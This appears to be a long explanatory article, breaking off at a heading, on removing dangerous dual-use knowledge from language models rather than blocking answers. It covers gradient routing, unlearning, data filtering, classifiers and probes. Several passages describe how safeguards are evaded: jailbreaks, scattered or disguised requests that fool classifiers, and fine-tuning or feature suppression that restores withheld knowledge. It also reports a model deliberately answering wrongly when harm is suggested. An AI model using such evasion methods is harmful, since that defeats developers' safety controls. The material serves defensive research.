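# Confining Dangerous Knowledge to Removable Parts of an AI Model

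## What it means to remove knowledge rather than block answers

Large language models learn dual-use knowledge from their training text, meaning knowledge that people can use for benefit or harm. Virology can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen, and knowledge of software flaws can help someone patch them or exploit them. AI companies mostly manage this risk by training a model to refuse harmful requests and running a separate system, usually a classifier, that screens its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that these safeguards do not change the knowledge stored in the model, and a determined attacker may still get past them to reach it. The alternative is to gather the knowledge into parameters whose location the developer knows, then delete those parameters or switch them off.

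### How a model stores what it learns

A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small research model has millions of them, and a large model has hundreds of billions. The model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the sum, and adds its result to the list passed to the next block.

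Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Ablation sets chosen parameters to zero or deletes them.

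Ordinary pretraining does not confine each topic to its own weights, and every training text can update every weight. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, reports that individual facts share parameters with other material as a result, so changing one fact can disturb unrelated knowledge.

### Where a developer can intervene

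The earliest way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks this among the most durable defences, because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. Most leading AI laboratories already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The drawback is that each filtered training run produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everybody else has to train twice.

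A developer can instead train the model on the dangerous text but control which parameters learn from it. This is called localisation during training. Its main technique, gradient routing, masks gradients so that selected data update only the parameters the developer chooses.

A model's weights can still be changed after training. Unlearning trains the model further to make it lose chosen knowledge. Knowledge editing alters selected weights directly, usually to change a specific fact the model states. Refusal training also changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline while leaving the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities the model already has.

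The last approach is the output filter, which is outside the model's weights and therefore protects only while somebody runs it. That is a serious weakness for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of such models can trivially disable external safeguards.

### A layer with one neuron deleted

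A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards to produce something it was already capable of producing. If the dangerous knowledge is in known parameters and the developer has deleted them, a jailbreak can't recover it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) likewise argued that after unlearning, even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge a malicious user needs. Deletion removes only what the model has stored, so a model without virology can still read a virology paper that a user or a search tool provides. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out this limit for data filtering, and it applies equally to deletion.

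A toy case shows what has to go right. Take a layer of four neurons, A to D, and a question with four possible answers. Each neuron adds something to the score of the right answer, while each of the three wrong answers has a fixed score of 2. A model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so a right answer with score *s* gets

p = e^s / (e^s + 3e^2).

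Neuron A helps with language in general and adds 1 to the right answer's score on every question. B adds 3 on cookery. C adds 3 on cell biology and 1 on virology. D adds 3 on virology and nothing on other subjects. The right answer therefore scores 4 on cookery, 4 on cell biology and 5 on virology, giving it probabilities of 71%, 71% and 87%. Deleting D lowers the virology score to 2, the same as each wrong answer, so the right answer's probability falls to 25%, which is chance. The scores for cookery and cell biology stay the same, so this is the best outcome ablation can have.

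Suppose instead that D also serves cell biology, adding 2 to the score there while C adds only 1. Before the deletion, this layer gives exactly the same answers as the first one, but deleting D lowers cell biology to 25% along with virology. Or suppose that some of the virology knowledge ended up in C, so that C and D add 2 each. Deleting D then leaves a virology score of 3 and a probability of 48%, well above guessing.

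| State of the layer | Cookery | Cell biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four neurons in place | 71% | 71% | 87% |
| D deleted; D served only virology | 71% | 71% | 25% |
| D deleted; D also served cell biology | 71% | 25% | 25% |
| D deleted; C held part of the virology | 71% | 71% | 48% |
| D kept; a new neuron E subtracts 3 on virology | 71% | 71% | 25% |

The third row is a case of entanglement, the overlap between target knowledge and knowledge worth keeping. Entanglement can arise because the model stores the two together unnecessarily, which better training might fix, or because the subject matter itself overlaps, which training cannot change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient Routing* that biological knowledge includes much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon. They claim that localisation plausibly offers a better trade-off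 between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge, though they do not think it avoids the trade-off.

### Suppression and removal

In the last row of the table, D still holds the virology, but an extra neuron, E, cancels its contribution. The layer's output is the same as in the second row, where the knowledge has been removed. In the last row the knowledge is only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but not expressed, and anyone who disables E gets all of it back.

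Real models contain something like neuron E. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn during unlearning to hide the target knowledge while leaving it intact. Turner (2024) gave a reason to expect this in *Gradient Routing*, a short talk on the method of the same name. Penalizing a model for correct predictions on certain data gives it an incentive to keep the capability and not show it on those data. The penalty acts on outputs, so the model can satisfy it by either hiding the ability or losing it.

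To say what removal would be, researchers divide the data in two. The forget set is the data whose knowledge should go, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge should stay. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, define the ideal result as the model that the developer would have got by retraining from scratch without the forget set. Writing p* for the output distribution of that ideal model, the task is to find

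p_u = argmin D(p, p*),

where p ranges over the models a given method can produce and D measures the distance between two distributions. The definition punishes damage to other knowledge as well as leftovers of the target. It also sets the bar lower than total ignorance. A model that never saw a virology paper will still get some virology right from general biology, and a removal method has no duty to do better than that.

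Matching p* in outputs is not quite enough, as neuron E shows, so Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. Behavioural suppression only stops the model from producing the material in response to ordinary prompts. What they call representation-level attenuation weakens the internal traces, but partial recovery remains possible. True forgetting requires the model to match the retrained one in its internals as well as its answers, and they found no unlearning method that achieves this.

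Deleting parameters does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone either. Ren and colleagues classify methods that find and prune the relevant parameters in a finished model as suppression. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that models pruned in this way can relearn the concept very quickly, and suggest that the exact sub-network for a task may be very hard to identify after training. Ablating part of a model removes knowledge only if that knowledge is stored nowhere else, which is the main reason to decide before training where the knowledge will go.

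Researchers usually distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model after removal on a little of the forgotten material and measure how fast the knowledge returns. In the toy layer, fine-tuning can undo the suppression by shrinking just neuron E's weight, whereas a layer without D has to learn its virology again. To avoid only measuring how well the model learns new facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested on others that nobody could guess from the first group. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy with the unlearning methods they tried.

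The result of a relearning test also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, in their main tests, and describe an adversary with this much data as limited. With much more data, even a model that never saw the forget set would partly acquire the knowledge. A relearning result therefore means little without a comparison to a data-filtered model fine-tuned in the same way.

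### What the two standard benchmarks measure

Most work on removing hazardous knowledge from finished models reports two scores. The first comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

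The test is called a "proxy" because a public test cannot contain the really dangerous material, so its questions cover that material's precursors, neighbours and components instead. To check whether this works, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public set, before and after unlearning.

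By their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the steps a weapon requires. The first inference needs care because WMDP alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression. Both the second and the last row of the toy table would produce a score of 25%. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it still identifies that answer.

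The other score measures whether the model has kept the rest of its knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, known as MMLU, to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question again has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

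MMLU's breadth is a weakness here because removing knowledge is most likely to damage closely related subjects. If accuracy in two of the 57 equally weighted subjects fell from 60% to the level of guessing, the average would drop by only about 1.2 points. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own unlearning method. One model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy fell steeply in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the target. Scores in these neighbouring subjects are more useful for judging a removal than the overall score.

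### Where the idea came from

Networks made of specialised parts date back to the early 1990s. Their best-known descendant is the mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each token to one or a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Training determines how the router divides the work, and nothing makes an expert correspond to a subject that a person would want to delete.

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) made that tie explicit in *DEMix Layers*. They replaced every MLP layer in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments, and used each document to train the expert for its source. One section of the paper is titled "Language Models with Removable Parts", though the unwanted content they had in mind was hate speech and extremism rather than weapons.

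Gururangan and colleagues tested removal by comparing a model with one expert switched off against a model trained without that expert's source. They measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Averaged over the eight sources, perplexity on text from the relevant source was 18.2 with all experts active, 28.5 with that source's expert off, and 30.6 for the model that had never trained on the source. Switching off the expert therefore produced most of the increase seen when the model had never trained on the source. But all the sources had trained the same attention heads, and the researchers warned that removing an expert did not guarantee complete forgetting.

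In October 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, a general way to control which data update which parts of a network. They demonstrated several uses, including deleting a dangerous capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Roland and colleagues extended it in July 2026 to support several separately removable modules in one model, and tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic collaborated on that work but has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

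## What output filters and refusal training protect, and what they leave in place

Removing knowledge is worthwhile only where refusal training and output filters fall short, so any removal method has to beat their measured performance.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training comes after pretraining. Human raters, or an AI model working from written principles, judge the model's responses, and further training makes the preferred responses more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. Developers also have people attack the model (red teaming), then fine-tune it on the attacks that succeeded. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of serving the model because it needs no second system at run time.

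The examples used in refusal training cover only some of the ways to ask. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found in preliminary experiments that fine-tuning against successful attacks in one setting, such as ordinary text, did not reliably protect a model in another, such as code. They also assembled a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons and tested them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by refusal training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time. The researchers had already discarded any that failed on a model without refusal training, so the training stopped only about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

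### The harm-pressure study

A failed refusal shows that the knowledge was still in the model, but a successful one doesn't show whether it was. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) investigated this by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions), about the same as random guessing. That score alone can't show whether the model had ever learned the subject.

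To find out what had happened, the researchers examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that they can match to a concept. One feature is normally active on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Even with the harmful statement in place, it was more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the model still represented which answer was right.

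The failure came in the next step, where certain attention heads normally pick out the correct answer and carry it forward to the output. With the harmful statement present, these heads no longer attended reliably to the correct answer. The researchers traced the interference to a feature they named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The feature corresponds to neuron E in the toy layer, but it diverts attention instead of subtracting from a score.

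The base model, which had only been pretrained, scored 100% with or without the harmful statements. Withholding therefore appeared during later training, but the researchers do not know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. It covers one small model and one artificial kind of question, and the model gave wrong answers where in normal use it would openly decline. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete, since turning down the feature for harm detection on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy. But the main result matters here even if it doesn't generalize far, because the researchers recovered the right answers without teaching the model anything.

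### Screening the conversation

An output filter uses classifiers to score how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's prompt. An output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model produces it, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users.

Sharma and colleagues trained such a pair using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for both categories. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained the classifiers on it.

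Their main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with each. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. A universal jailbreak raises that chance because the steps are no longer independent, and a strategy that worked on the first will probably work on the rest.

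To look for a universal jailbreak, Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an unrestricted model's answer on an automatically graded checklist. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. No report had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine reports had more than six. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

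This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of the assembled jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers had spent their effort on the prototype, and the evidence for the later version came from automated tests.

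Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer, innocent text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

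Disguise also worsens the answers an attacker gets. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Probes that read activations

The classifiers described so far are language models themselves, which makes it expensive to run them on every conversation. A probe is much smaller and works from the protected model's activations, the numbers that pass between its blocks. The model has to compute these anyway. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives token *t* the score

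p_t = σ(w · h_t + b),

where h_t is the list of activations at that token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training a probe to act in the middle of an answer raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange carries the label "harmful" too. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the raw scores, before σ, over 16 tokens and then weighting each position's training loss by

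w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score at position *t* and the sum runs over all positions *s*. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In an exchange that really is harmless, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm.

The final system runs a probe on all traffic and sends the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. It then combines the two scores. Red teamers attacked this system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model.

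| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Added compute, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

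These figures are much better evidence of lower cost than of greater robustness. At the third system's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time, so the result in the last row could easily be luck. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system either, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

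Google DeepMind studied probes for a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts could fail badly on very long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because averaging dilutes the scores of a few harmful tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which cut the misses to 3%.

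They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary short request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a harmless short question about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
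| Missed an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed an attack using a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed an attack that another AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Gemini 2.5 Flash is close to reliable against someone trying to get past it. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though with wide error bars. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their tests covered only the text going into the model.

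A more recent probe covers both sides of the conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained this probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, on Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and its training labels mark individual passages as harmful or harmless. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same text, caught 72.7%. When the limit was tightened to 1%, the probe caught 65.0%.

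Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already made on Beam. The share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is probably the best case for the probe, because the attacker had received no feedback from it and could not adapt. At least one successful attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. With a dedicated extra processor and 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output per second by only 0.6%.

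### What a filter does better than removal

A developer can update a filter to cover a new threat without changing the model, by rewriting the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. Sharma and colleagues used this method to fix weaknesses as they noticed them during development, without having to collect data by hand. Removable parameters are much less flexible. As with data filtering, the developer has to choose the subject before or during training, so there is no module to switch off for a threat that nobody foresaw.

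Filters also catch dangerous material that the user supplies, which deleting knowledge from the model does not stop. A classifier scores the text of the exchange, whether the knowledge in it came from the model's weights or from the user's documents.

Because the knowledge stays in the model, legitimate users can still draw on it, at least when the filter can tell them apart from attackers. An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues found refusals in an extra 0.38% of conversations overall, but the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The people who lose answers are disproportionately those who work on subjects close to the dangerous one, just as removing knowledge from a model does most damage to neighbouring knowledge. Alfano and colleagues saw a similar pattern within conversations. At the 5% setting, their probe flagged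 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations but 21% of the harmless passages in conversations that also contained harm, although some of those passages looked mislabelled when the researchers checked them by hand.

Sometimes the company restricts legitimate work on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to limit biological research that could also help someone make weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). A biologist whose work falls outside the permitted uses then gets no more help than a model without the knowledge would give, yet an attacker could still reach the knowledge because it remains in the model.

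A model's harmless answers can also help other models gain harmful capabilities. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless outputs from well-guarded models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. A filter that checks each exchange separately would find nothing harmful to block in those outputs.

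### When someone else holds the weights

Everything above assumes that the attacker can only send prompts to a system the company runs. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight or stolen model can run it without the filter. This is true even if the filter is a probe, which depends on the model's internals but is a separate set of numbers that they can choose not to load.

Refusal training remains in the weights when a model is copied, but whoever holds the weights can change them. Further fine-tuning can undo the refusals, and the harm-pressure study suggests that suppressing a single internal feature may sometimes be enough. The research organisation FAR.AI built TamperBench to compare how well models resist such changes. According to its *All Publications* page, the benchmark covers 21 models and nine types of attack, and jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning, was generally the most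 severe. Some training methods resist tampering better than others, but with all of them the attacker already has the protected knowledge on disk.

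## Choosing the target and filtering it out of the training data

Before a developer can filter, unlearn or isolate dangerous knowledge, somebody has to mark the text that teaches it. Any mistake in the marking affects every later step.

### Where to draw the boundary

The target can be a whole topic or a set of specific facts. A topic is easier to label, because a classifier can recognise writing about virology without judging whether a particular passage would help anyone make a weapon. But removing a whole topic also removes a lot of harmless knowledge. Removing only specific facts preserves more of that knowledge, but someone might work the facts out from what remains.

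In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic project on CBRN weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried something close to each approach. One of their methods searched for names on a list of sensitive items, and another classified text with a small language model fine-tuned on harmful and harmless examples. Adding the list to the classifier didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

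The clearest measurements of how wide the boundary should be come from protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence much as other language models predict words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with four nested sets of proteins excluded from the data. The widest exclusion removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. For a model with 650 million parameters, the widest exclusion removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest (4.8% of the data against 0.11%) but damaged the model's predictions on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

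### Labelling documents or tokens

Most filters keep or remove whole documents. This is simple, but a dangerous passage can be part of a long, harmless document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A document-level filter has to either keep such passages or discard the text around them.

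The alternative is to label individual tokens. The model still trains on the rest of the document, but the developer either ignores its predictions of the labelled tokens or replaces those tokens with a blank marker. The researchers tested this with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. When both methods worsened medical predictions equally, filtering tokens harmed biology predictions less than filtering documents did. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens left a model about as good at predicting medical text as one trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30.

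Token labels are harder to get because nobody has a large collection of text marked word by word. The researchers made their own using Gemma 2 9B. They found 600 of the model's internal features that matched medical concepts and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the full training set. The classifier read the text in both directions, since the words that show whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term may come after it.

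The weakness of both kinds of label is that they identify text about a subject, which is only roughly the same as text that teaches a model the dangerous skill. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes the same point about more refined filters, which still only estimate what the model will learn from the data left in.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

precision = harmful documents flagged / all documents flagged

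recall = harmful documents flagged / all harmful documents

A filter with low precision discards useful text, and one with low recall lets dangerous text into the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with its first filter, a blocklist of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from research papers related to biological threats. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of the terms. In a test it had 98% recall but 44% precision, so it missed 2 of every 100 harmful documents, and 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

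Both figures are probably too high. The test combined scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and web pages, but it included only web pages that the blocklist had flagged, so it left out any harmful ones that the blocklist had missed. Harmful documents also made up more than a third of the test, far more than their share of ordinary web text, and precision falls as harmful documents become rarer.

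A second classifier, which estimated the probability that each flagged document was on target, gives a rough idea of the blocklist's precision on real training data. Removing only the documents with a probability above 50% would have taken out 0.94% of the main training set, or about one in nine of the flagged documents. If the classifier was right, the blocklist's precision on real data was nearer 11% than 44%. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues instead set the threshold at about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text.

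A filter can also score well on test documents but fail on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On test documents written by an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

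*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measured the effect of labelling errors by randomly flipping some of its classifier's labels. When the labels were nearly all correct, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal and filtering out far more text. This worked better in larger models, which could still learn most of the useful material from the remaining text, though heavy filtering made every model somewhat worse overall.

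### Why localisation is compared with filtering

The ideal result of removal is a model trained without the forget set. A perfect filter would produce that model, and a real filter approximates it. Localisation should therefore be compared with filtering, using the same data and the same imperfect labels. After ablation, a localised model should know as little about the target as the filtered model does, keep as much other knowledge and be as hard to retrain on the target. Three studies show that this is a high standard.

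### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific text and question-answering examples. For one filtered model, they removed every document that the blocklist flagged. For the other, they did the same in the first stage, but in the last stage they kept flagged documents that passed the second classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

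The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP and found many of its questions too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, well above chance. So they removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version, called cloze, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

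| Training data | WMDP biology, all questions | WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, then second classifier in the last stage | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version but well above chance on multiple choice, either because they retained some relevant knowledge or because some of the remaining questions could also be guessed. The second filter had almost no effect on MMLU.

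The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the target subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. By their measure, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

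Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of 300 million tokens costs only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a genuinely dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test how good the text has to be.

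They also doubt that filtering works on every kind of target. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Toxic language or a willingness to follow harmful requests, by contrast, doesn't depend on particular facts. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

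### Anthropic's paired training runs

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure it against random guessing:

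(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Filtering too aggressively lowered performance most in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and some of that lead may have come from guessable questions of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Results from a model with so little of the target knowledge can't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise learn much more of it. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning attacks for future work.

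### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues worked partly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They studied protein models because developers usually release these with open weights and often try to make them safer by filtering their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

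The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the corresponding models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more as models grew, and had almost no effect on performance on other proteins.

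The average hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the damage to sequence prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the mutation test, the researchers could be confident of damage only for retroviruses, and the family that includes influenza lost just 0.018. One likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and so had more ability to lose. A developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained very little from this filter. The researchers also trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain.

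Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time, although the cost rose steeply with model size. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) summarises filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A shortage of training text might slow someone attacking a language model, but it gives little protection here because most viral sequences are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse biological models but doesn't block them outright. Scale, an AI data company, reports from joint research with several universities and safety organisations that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that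 common techniques can recover it.

### Adding suppression to a filter

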